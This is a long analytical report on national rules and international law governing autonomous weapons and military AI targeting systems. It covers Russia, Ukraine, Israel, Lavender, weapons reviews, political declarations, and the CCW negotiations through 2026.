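People still seem to make most Russian strike decisions. According to the Lieber Institute, machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, but a human commander makes the final decision to attack. A possible exception is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has examined captured drones, but it also has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, and a capability found in the wreckage doesn't show how the crew used it.

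Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and can't be blocked by radio jammers. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any moment, so these weapons satisfy almost any definition of human control. Yet Russian forces have used them to deliberately hunt civilians, in what people have called a "human safari". Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a casualty total 120 percent higher than in 2024.

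Mako takes these figures as evidence against Russia's claim that AI-assisted weapons improve compliance with the law. The evidence is weak, because a pilot who chases a cyclist isn't being misled by the software. The figures are clearer evidence that human control does not protect civilians when the person in control wants to kill them.

### Ukraine

No Ukrainian rule comparable to the US directive is public, but Ukraine had at least an informal limit early in the war. In a January 2023 Associated Press report, Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel and co-founder of a drone organisation, said that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons and that Ukraine had not crossed this line "yet". In the same report, Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous drones a logical and inevitable next step.

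Ukraine has joined Additional Protocol I and must review new weapons. Its diplomatic position is more favourable to new rules than Russia's. Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that were willing to accept a new protocol in November 2026.

The most common form of autonomy in Ukrainian drones is **terminal guidance**, in which software steers the last part of the flight. It works as follows:

1. A pilot flies the drone towards the target by watching its video.
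2. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software locks on to its image.
3. The drone keeps that image in the centre of its camera view and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails.

Drones most often lose contact in the last few hundred metres. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from almost seven to fewer than one and a half, a gain that an army short of drones and pilots will not readily give up.

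Under the US definitions, a drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target. After lock-on, however, the pilot can no longer change their mind. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, long enough for a bus to stop beside the target. The tracking software can also switch to a similar object nearby if smoke or branches hide the target. A short lock-on distance limits both dangers, so a rule about that distance might protect civilians better than a general requirement for a human in the loop.

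Software that also finds the target is a much bigger step, and Ukraine may already have taken it on a small scale. In October 2023 the developer of the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out attacks without an operator's involvement. The developer had a product to sell, and nobody has published evidence of a particular strike. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists still described such attacks as limited to select instances.

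Outsiders will find it hard to tell when that changes, because the same drone can have one mode in which the pilot marks the target vehicle and another in which the software does, and the explosion looks the same either way. The Lieber Institute judges that Ukraine's use of AI has been more restrained than Russia's and generally in line with the law, but it does not compare figures for the two sides.

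### Israel

Israel has not published a directive on autonomy in weapons either. At the CCW, it has said that human judgment will always be part of the process and that people can apply it at different points in a weapon's life, a position close to the American one. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, though it says it reviews the legality of new weapons. It also opposes a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), names Israel, the United States and Russia among only about a dozen states that do.

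One Israeli rule does have legal force. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army needs well-founded, carefully verified information before it treats a civilian as taking part in hostilities. It also required an independent investigation after each such attack. A name on a computer's list would hardly meet the court's standard for information unless somebody had checked it, though the court was not thinking of AI.

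#### Targeting software in Gaza

The reports about Gaza concern decision-support systems. **The Gospel** recommends buildings and other structures to attack. **Lavender** rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 in a day.

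In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army had approved the software after checking a sample by hand and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another system signalled when suspects had entered their family homes, where the air force often bombed them.

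If both figures are correct, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is male would miss nearly all such errors. The checks also didn't need to be so quick. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 officers working eight hours a day.

The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the army's additional restrictions.

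The two accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but only partly about how people reviewed its output, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. Officers may have had orders to check each name but skipped the check when commanders demanded more targets. Other analysts may also have studied a target before the 20-second review began, or the reports of such short reviews may be wrong, as Kahn and colleagues suspect. The army could largely settle the question by publishing how long its reviews took and how many recommendations officers rejected.

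The limits commanders set on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the software. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, even on low-ranking fighters. Under that limit, careful checks would have spared people whom Lavender had wrongly flagged, but not the families of those it had flagged correctly.

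None of this would have breached the US directive, even if it had applied to Israel, because it leaves out decision-support systems.

### India, Turkey and Pakistan

India opposes a binding treaty as premature and wants to keep the discussion in the CCW. In December 2023 it was one of four states that voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. India has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 doesn't oblige it to review new weapons. But it has begun to set standards for its own forces. In October 2024 its chief of defence staff launched a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy. The framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and none of them specifies which decisions a person must make.

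Bot Mutiny reports that Turkey exports armed drones to many countries and prefers a non-binding agreement. Turkey is also outside Additional Protocol I and has no public rule on human control. The most famous claim about autonomous weapons concerns a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used it against retreating fighters the year before, and that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed anyone by itself. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The panel's and STM's statements could both be true if the operator marked the target before the link failed, as Ukrainian pilots do.

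Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, earlier than almost any other state. In November 2025 it was one of 44 delegations behind a joint paper on the UN talks, submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025). At the November 2026 conference it warned that the decision on negotiations "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Pakistan has a practical reason to want a ban, because India can afford to spend far more on military technology. It has published no equivalent rule for its own forces, and campaigning for a treaty does not prevent a state from buying or building the weapons in the meantime.

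### Six countries compared

In the table below, "not public" means that a rule may exist but outsiders can't see it. The entries for China, Russia and Israel come mostly from diplomatic statements, whereas US and British officials have internal orders to follow. The US waiver at least specifies who can set the review aside and on what grounds, though it looks like a weakness beside the blanks in the same row.

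| Point | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human involvement | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; commanders set limits for the rest | "Always under human control"; a ban only on weapons with all five features | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses | Human judgment at some point in the weapon's life |
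| Legal force | Internal directive | Policy statement and internal order | Policy statement | Diplomatic proposal | Diplomatic position, plus internal guidelines from 2022 | Diplomatic position; a 2006 court judgment covers some attacks on people |
| Approval before fielding | Senior review for some autonomous weapons, plus legal review | Level of approval depends on ethical risk, plus legal review | Ordinary procurement and legal review | Treaty requires a legal review; process not public | Treaty requires a legal review; process not public | Says it conducts legal reviews; process not public |
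| Weapons aimed at people | Allowed, but can't use the exemptions for defensive weapons | No separate ban | No separate ban | Suggests a separate category, but no ban | No separate rule | No separate rule public |
| Decision-support systems | Outside the directive | Covered | Outside the 2021 ethics opinion | No military rule public | Encourages their use; no military rule public | Army says analysts must check each target independently |
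| Power to waive | Deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent need | Teams that can't yet comply may plan to do so later | None published | Not public | Not public | Not public |

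## Do national rules or existing law bind other states?

One state's rules on human control do not bind any other state, but international humanitarian law binds them all. It requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. States disagree on whether it also requires a person to approve each target. The most convincing reading is that it usually doesn't, though it can in particular cases.

The US directive is an order from the Pentagon to its own staff, so a Russian or Chinese commander has no duty to follow it. Proclaiming it to the whole world would not change this. Under the 2006 *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, one state's declaration creates obligations for other states only if they clearly accept them. If Washington asked buyers of its drones to apply the directive's standard, a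 buyer that agreed in a binding contract or treaty would have a duty to do so, but the duty would come from the agreement.

### When a promise binds the state that makes it

A state can bind itself by making a public promise. The leading authority is the Nuclear Tests cases, which Australia and New Zealand brought in 1973 to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 its president and ministers announced that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last.

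The exact wording of France's statements mattered. A French embassy note in June said that the tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", and New Zealand's prime minister replied that this was not an unqualified renunciation. Later statements dropped the phrase. When a journalist pointed this out in October, the French defence minister agreed that it was missing. The International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself and that New Zealand's claim therefore no longer had any purpose.

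A promise of this kind has to meet several conditions:

- **Intention:** the state makes the promise publicly and means to be legally bound. Nobody has to accept it or give anything in return.
- **Wording:** the terms are clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, courts choose the narrower reading.
- **Authority:** the speaker has the power to commit the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have it automatically, and other ministers may have it within their own field.

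Courts also consider the circumstances and how other states reacted. Once bound, a state can't revoke its promise arbitrarily, although a fundamental change of circumstances may help to justify revoking it.

The narrow reading helped France in 1995, when it resumed underground tests and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

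Courts have also found that some firm-sounding promises were not legally binding. Mali's head of state told a news agency that the country would accept a mediation commission's decision on its border even if the line ran through the capital. In 1986 judges found that his statement created no legal duty, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary reciprocal agreement. Governments discussing autonomous weapons are in a similar position, since they could write a treaty if they wanted to be bound.

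The table applies the conditions to the main statements made so far.

| Statement | Who made it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| France will not entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control (2019) | Armed forces minister | Possibly, but it covers only machines that few armies want |
| Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any (2022) | Defence ministry | Probably not, because it describes an intention that the government can change |
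| States should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons (2022) | Chinese diplomats | No, because it proposes a rule for states to agree on |
| Humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (2026) | Xi and Trump, as reported by the US Treasury secretary | Not as reported, because there are two versions and no public text |
| Weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment (2023) | Deputy secretary of defense | No, because it is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite |

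The French statement comes closest to a binding promise. In the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice also gave weight to a defence minister's words, although it treated them as part of a series of statements led by the president's. But a judge who read "fully autonomous" as narrowly as France's own ethics committee does would find that the promise does not cover the brigade's loitering munition.

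A state could easily make a binding promise. For example, its president could tell the UN General Assembly that the country will never field a weapon that selects people as targets without an operator's approval, and that it accepts this as a legal obligation. Government lawyers know what makes such a promise binding, but none of the governments in the table has said anything so definite.

### Could similar national rules become customary law?

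If enough states followed similar rules, those rules could become customary law and bind states that had never adopted them. The test, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), requires that states generally follow a practice and that they do so because they accept it as law.

Practice includes what states say as well as what they do, such as military orders, statutes, diplomatic notes and conduct in battle. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it needn't be old. It is usually harder to show that states accept the practice as law. Most governments roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, for example, but none thinks international law requires it.

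Whether existing practice is enough to establish a rule depends on how much human control the rule would require. The easiest rule to establish would require people to exercise some judgment over the use of force and remain responsible for it. In 2019 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, affirmed that human judgment is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Seventy states made a similar joint statement in 2022, according to the ICRC. The published American, British, Israeli and Russian positions are all compatible with such a rule, but it would also allow the brigade's drone, because a commander chose its area, duration and type of target.

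A duty to supervise every weapon in real time would be harder to establish. Armed forces supervise almost all their autonomous weapons, but they have practical reasons to do so apart from law, such as avoiding shooting down their own aircraft. Britain and the United States also present their standards largely as policy rather than law. The practice isn't entirely consistent, since most mines operate unsupervised and a loitering munition may keep searching for targets after jamming cuts its radio link.

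The evidence suggests that no customary rule requires a person to approve each target. Automatic naval missile defences and the Harpy have operated without such approval for decades. For such a rule to form, states would have to change what they do and come to regard the older practice as unlawful.

Silence can count as acceptance, but only if other states were in a position to react and the situation called for a reaction. The developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone said it had attacked without an operator, but foreign governments don't know which mode the crew used or what the drone hit, so their failure to protest is weak evidence that they consider such attacks lawful. Their silence would be stronger evidence if an army had openly announced a campaign of unsupervised strikes.

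Under the UN General Assembly's own text, a resolution can't create customary law by itself, but it can provide evidence of that law or contribute to its development.

Even if a stricter rule formed, some states might be exempt as **persistent objectors**. A state must object clearly while the rule is forming, make its objection known to other states, and keep objecting. Russia has a fairly strong claim to exemption from any rule requiring "meaningful human control", since it has rejected the phrase and called existing law sufficient. The United States could point to its consistent preference for "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, opposing a treaty isn't quite the same as denying a customary duty, so the United States would be wise to do both.

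China would have more trouble showing that it has objected persistently, because its support for a treaty has varied.

The exemption may seldom be needed. If the United States, Russia, Israel and other heavy users of autonomous weapons all rejected a rule, critics could plausibly argue that state practice was too unrepresentative to create it. Objecting also does not exempt a state from peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart. The International Law Commission counts the basic rules of humanitarian law among them, so Russia could not exempt itself from the ban on attacking civilians by objecting to it.

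### Does humanitarian law already require a human decision?

The basic law of war already binds China and Russia. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that the fundamental principles of the law of war are customary law and apply to all states. Both were Pentagon officials at the time, and one worked on autonomous weapons policy, so campaigners are not the only people who hold this view. The disagreement is about what those principles require when software selects the target.

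The argument that a person must decide on each attack runs as follows:

1. Humanitarian law places duties on people. Additional Protocol I, for instance, addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. These people must determine whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
3. The answers depend on the situation, and a stored target profile can't capture everything relevant.
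4. Each time a weapon selects and strikes something, it carries out a separate attack.
5. A person must therefore make these determinations for each target before the weapon strikes it.

The ICRC supports much of this reasoning, but it does not conclude that somebody must approve every strike. In its view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that person can make the required judgment then if the limits on the weapon are strict enough to cover every strike it might make. A lawyer arguing that somebody must approve every strike would also have to show that judgment at activation comes too early.

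When the targets are people, it can be hard to tell who may lawfully be attacked. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who is taking them to help the enemy can temporarily lose that protection. A camera image could look the same in both cases. Surrender is also difficult to recognise, because some states treat a white flag as a wish to surrender and others as a wish to talk. A soldier can also become a protected person in the few seconds it takes to drop a rifle, possibly long after the weapon was launched.

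The ICRC warns that an army using swarms of weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury might also breach the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). The case is much weaker against weapons that target warships and radars, whose status as military objectives is stable.

#### The reply: the law governs results

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that humanitarian law limits what armies may hit and how much harm they may cause, but leaves them free to choose how they comply. If software distinguishes a launcher from a lorry more reliably than a tired soldier does, they see no reason for the law to require a soldier to do it. The US position is compatible with this view. According to the Congressional Research Service, "human judgment" in US policy means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does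 not require manual control of the weapon.

Landmines are good evidence that general law does not require a person to approve each target. A mine strikes whoever or whatever sets it off, without anyone approving the target. If general law already forbade this, states would hardly have needed a separate treaty in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and anti-vehicle mines would be unlawful too. A CCW protocol applies several precautions when soldiers lay the mine, which suggests that judgment in advance can be enough.

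But the reply goes too far if it means that only results matter. Suppose the brigade launches its drone without looking at any reconnaissance and, by luck, destroys a launcher in an empty field. The commander has still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Proportionality also depends on the harm the attacker expected, so a commander who expected a massacre acted unlawfully even if everyone escaped. If the commander reasonably expected no civilian harm, the attack may have been lawful even if a family died.

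Proportionality is also hard to judge at launch because a target's value can change. Imagine that the brigade sends five drones against four launchers guarding a corridor its helicopters must fly through. The first four drones destroy the four launchers. The fifth then finds a damaged launcher beside a farmhouse. Destroying it would gain the brigade almost nothing, so even a modest risk to the family in the farmhouse could be excessive, but the drone will dive anyway unless someone stops it. The ICRC accepts that commanders may judge each strike in light of a larger attack, such as an operation against a whole air-defence system. That helps justify the first four strikes more than the fifth.

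#### When approval becomes compulsory

The duty to take feasible precautions can sometimes require a person to approve the target, even though no general rule does. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. The ICRC argues that the speed of an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an army from taking a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed.

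Suppose the brigade has both versions of its drone, and the radio link works well. If the crew could check each picture without losing the target, and this would reduce the danger to lorry drivers, the law may require the version that waits for approval. If jamming makes the check impossible, the brigade may be able to use the other version in open country, but near a town it might have to use a different weapon or wait. What the law requires depends on the options available to the commander, so a well-equipped army may have to take precautions that a poorer one can't.

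Existing law also prohibits some weapons entirely. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if users can't understand, predict or explain what it will strike. It thinks this probably includes weapons that use machine learning to change how they select targets after launch. If the ICRC is right, no state may use such a weapon, whatever its national policy permits. But the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, which is one reason it wants a treaty.

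### The Martens clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons also rely on the **Martens clause**, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. It provides that where treaties have no rule, people remain protected by customary law, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Versions appear in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that public conscience was strongly against fully autonomous weapons. It noted that 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban, more than 100 had called for a legally binding instrument, and nearly every state that spoke at a CCW meeting that April had stressed human control. It argued that a consensus for meaningful human control is effectively a consensus for banning weapons that lack it.

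The political point is reasonable, but the legal one is weaker. States that support "human control" can mean very different things by it, as the Russian and Dutch positions show. Only 26 states wanted a ban at the time, and the Congressional Research Service put the number at about 30 in March 2026. The calls for a treaty suggest that many governments thought existing law did not already ban the weapons. Human Rights Watch itself concluded that new law was needed.

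Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can ban a weapon by itself or only confirms that other unwritten rules still apply. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with new military technology, but did not find that it, or any other rule, prohibited nuclear weapons in all circumstances. A court is therefore unlikely to find that the clause bans a far less destructive weapon, such as a drone that hunts air-defence vehicles.

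The principle of humanity doesn't always favour a human decision, either. If tests showed that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than its alternatives, its defenders could cite the principle too. The clause is more persuasive against weapons that target people, because many object to a machine choosing human targets even if it makes few mistakes.

### Weapons reviews

Humanitarian law applies to every attack, but a government can discover many problems before a weapon reaches its troops. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to begin reviewing a weapon when they study or develop it, and to review weapons they buy from abroad.

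More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, but the United States, India, Israel, Turkey, Pakistan and Iran have not. States outside the protocol must still obey customary law, though lawyers disagree about whether custom requires reviews. The ICRC considers reviews essential for these states too. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that the United States has conducted reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed.

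A weapons review covers only a weapon's normal or expected uses and does not approve any particular attack. The brigade's drone could pass review because it works well in open country, but a commander could still break the law by sending it over a crowded town.

Each government reviews its own weapons, and no international inspector checks the results. Only a small minority of the protocol's parties have published their review procedures. Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and a few others have explained how their reviews work, but they seldom disclose the findings on a particular weapon. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since an enemy could exploit a list of the errors a drone makes. A government could still publish who conducts its reviews, what evidence the reviewers require, and how often they reject or restrict a weapon.

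#### Software that changes after the review

Lawyers designed the review process for weapons that stay much the same for years, but an army may want to retrain a drone's software every few weeks on new video from the front. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review if a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Wood and Hamilton point out that even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour considerably, and that testing a version can take longer than producing the next one.

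Suppose tests and legal review take 30 days, and the manufacturer releases new software every 14 days. By the time officials approve version 1, versions 2 and 3 are ready. The brigade must either use software that is two versions old, perhaps against an enemy who has learned to fool it, or use software that no lawyer has assessed.

An update might also help the system find more camouflaged launchers but raise the share of civilian lorries it misidentifies from 1% to 3%. On the motorway with 500 lorries, the expected number of false matches would rise from five to 15. A hit rate measured only on military vehicles would not show this increase.

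Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would give input at the company's discretion and would not add oversight. This should catch some problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But advisers who have spent months helping to design a weapon may find it hard to judge it impartially, so someone else should still make the final decision.

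Reviewers could also put every update through a fixed test that includes, say, 300 civilian lorries. If the software misidentified none of them, they could be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate was below one in a hundred, as long as the images resembled what the drone would see in the field. A computer could run such a test overnight, but it would be difficult to collect new images quickly enough when the army moved from farmland to a city or when snow fell.

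### What states have promised politically

Because the law leaves so much open, governments have also tried to agree on good practice that isn't legally binding. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by November 1 of that year, and 58 had a year later.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. Under them, states should take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They should also train personnel to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and have safeguards such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states say they "will"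 implement these measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so.

Much of the declaration comes from American policy. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's senior review as an example of the oversight it calls for, and trace its measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles. But the declaration covers much more than the US directive does, including weapons, decision-support systems and payroll software. An ally that follows the declaration would have to train officers who approve targets from an AI-generated list, even though the directive doesn't cover that list.

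The declaration refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control", which the brigade already has. It doesn't require a person to approve an attack, and it doesn't use the phrase "human control". Its transparency measure covers audits by a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no access. It has no procedure for complaints or inspections. Because the declaration is expressly non-binding, it would fail the intention test from the Nuclear Tests cases, and it is weak evidence that endorsers accept any of its measures as customary law.

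China and Russia did not endorse the US guardrails for military use of AI. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that Israel and Ukraine were also missing from an early list, and guessed that this was because both were using AI in war. The list later nearly doubled, so countries missing from the early version may have endorsed the guardrails since.

#### The REAIM summits

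The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported the initiative at first but no longer do.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 or 60, depending on the source | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
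| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, at least 45 later | No | No |

The sources give different figures for The Hague. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, gives the lower one, and *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, gives the higher. Reuters also described the Hague document as "modest", and critics noted that it didn't address AI-guided drones.

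Of the 85 states that attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 signed a declaration there, committing themselves to 20 principles, including human responsibility over AI-powered weapons. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), another Reuters report, explains that strained relations between the United States and Europe made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts. A commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but according to RSIS, the final document left this out.

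The later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Ukraine signed even though a country fighting for survival has the most obvious reason to avoid restrictions, but a non-binding text constrains it little. Poland and the three Baltic states, all NATO members that border Russia or its ally Belarus, are missing.

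The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Existing law eases the dilemma only where its meaning is clear. Refusing to bomb civilians puts a government at no special disadvantage, because its enemies have the same legal duty. But a government may put itself at a disadvantage if it insists on approving every target, since its rivals can plausibly say that the law never required it.

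## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons produced?

After 12 years of talks, governments have agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a non-binding set of elements for a future agreement, and have given themselves two more years to write it. No state has accepted a new legal duty. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put off deciding whether the agreement will be a treaty.

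### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty whose specific rules are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from fighting. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, though in a civil war it may also cover the armed groups that such a state is fighting. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would come into force six months after the twentieth state accepted it.

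The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. Its protocol on leftover explosives dates from 2003, but it mainly concerns cleaning up after a war.

Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a special conference on a new protocol, an option Panama raised in September 2026. That could start negotiations despite Russian objections but probably couldn't complete them, because the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus.

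The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can take part in the group, and most of its experts are diplomats and military lawyers.

The group's first substantive result was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others concern legal reviews and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons. The principles aren't binding, and they don't define an autonomous weapon or list the decisions that a person must make.

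In 2023 the parties asked the group to go further and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft. The group had three years, its longest mandate so far, according to its Dutch chair's briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

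### The September 2026 text

The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough but only a mixed success as a definition.

Under the definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and technology and is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This definition is narrower than the US directive's in one way, because the directive also covers weapons that don't kill.

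On the group's last day, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. In den Bosch also said that a weapon falls outside the definition if people have picked a specific group of targets, but not if they have picked only a class of targets, which is the same distinction as in the US directive.

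The brigade's loitering munition is therefore an autonomous weapon under both texts. The UN definition may be stricter about the version that waits for the crew's approval but has an unused setting for choosing targets on its own. That version might not need the Pentagon's senior review, but under the chair's reading, its capability alone would probably bring it within the UN definition.

Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that only assists. Under the new wording, a network in which one sensor spots a vehicle, a separate program checks it and a drone attacks it might count as a single autonomous weapon. States might then have to conduct a legal review of the sensor and the program too. That would partly close the gap that the US directive leaves around targeting software,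 but Sari doubts that states clearly intended this result.

#### "Control and human judgment"

The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that states comply with the law of armed conflict. Robert in den Bosch and the American delegate both treated this as one of the group's main achievements at a preparatory meeting the week after, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting.

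The word order in the September phrase, "control and human judgment", may matter because "human" describes only "judgment". In earlier wording, "human" can describe both nouns. A 2025 paper by the chair, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, was about "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the ICRC described the July 2026 draft as requiring "human judgement and control". Russia has long said that a higher-level control system could switch a weapon off, so it could accept the September phrase without promising human control. France, however, told the other parties that the report reaffirmed human control.

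How much control the standard requires also depends on what the control is for. If its purpose is to secure compliance with the law, a state that trusts its software can argue that little control is necessary. Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Turkey said that the text does not require constant human control and allows a weapon to act alone within limits a person has already authorised, a reading under which the brigade's drone complies.

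Turkey went further and declared that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It also denied that its agreement showed acceptance of customary law. That denial will make the report harder to use as evidence of a new customary rule. Panama, which wants a treaty, agrees that the elements aren't binding.

#### What the group left out

Consensus cost the text several of its more specific rules. France listed some of the gaps:

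- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified;
- limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission;
- the technical content of tests;
- how accountability would work in practice.

The second of these had been in the December 2025 draft. Its removal matters because a commander's limits constrain little if the software can extend them. Panama also regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

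Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report. The American delegate said the group had run out of time on topics such as when to review a modified weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that provisional wording on mission changes already existed nine months earlier.

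Human Rights Watch argues in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the talks' report doesn't reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has proposed a stricter treaty since 2021, in two parts. It would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others.

The bans would cover weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and weapons aimed at people. The July draft already contained something close to the first ban. It prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, which largely restates the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks.

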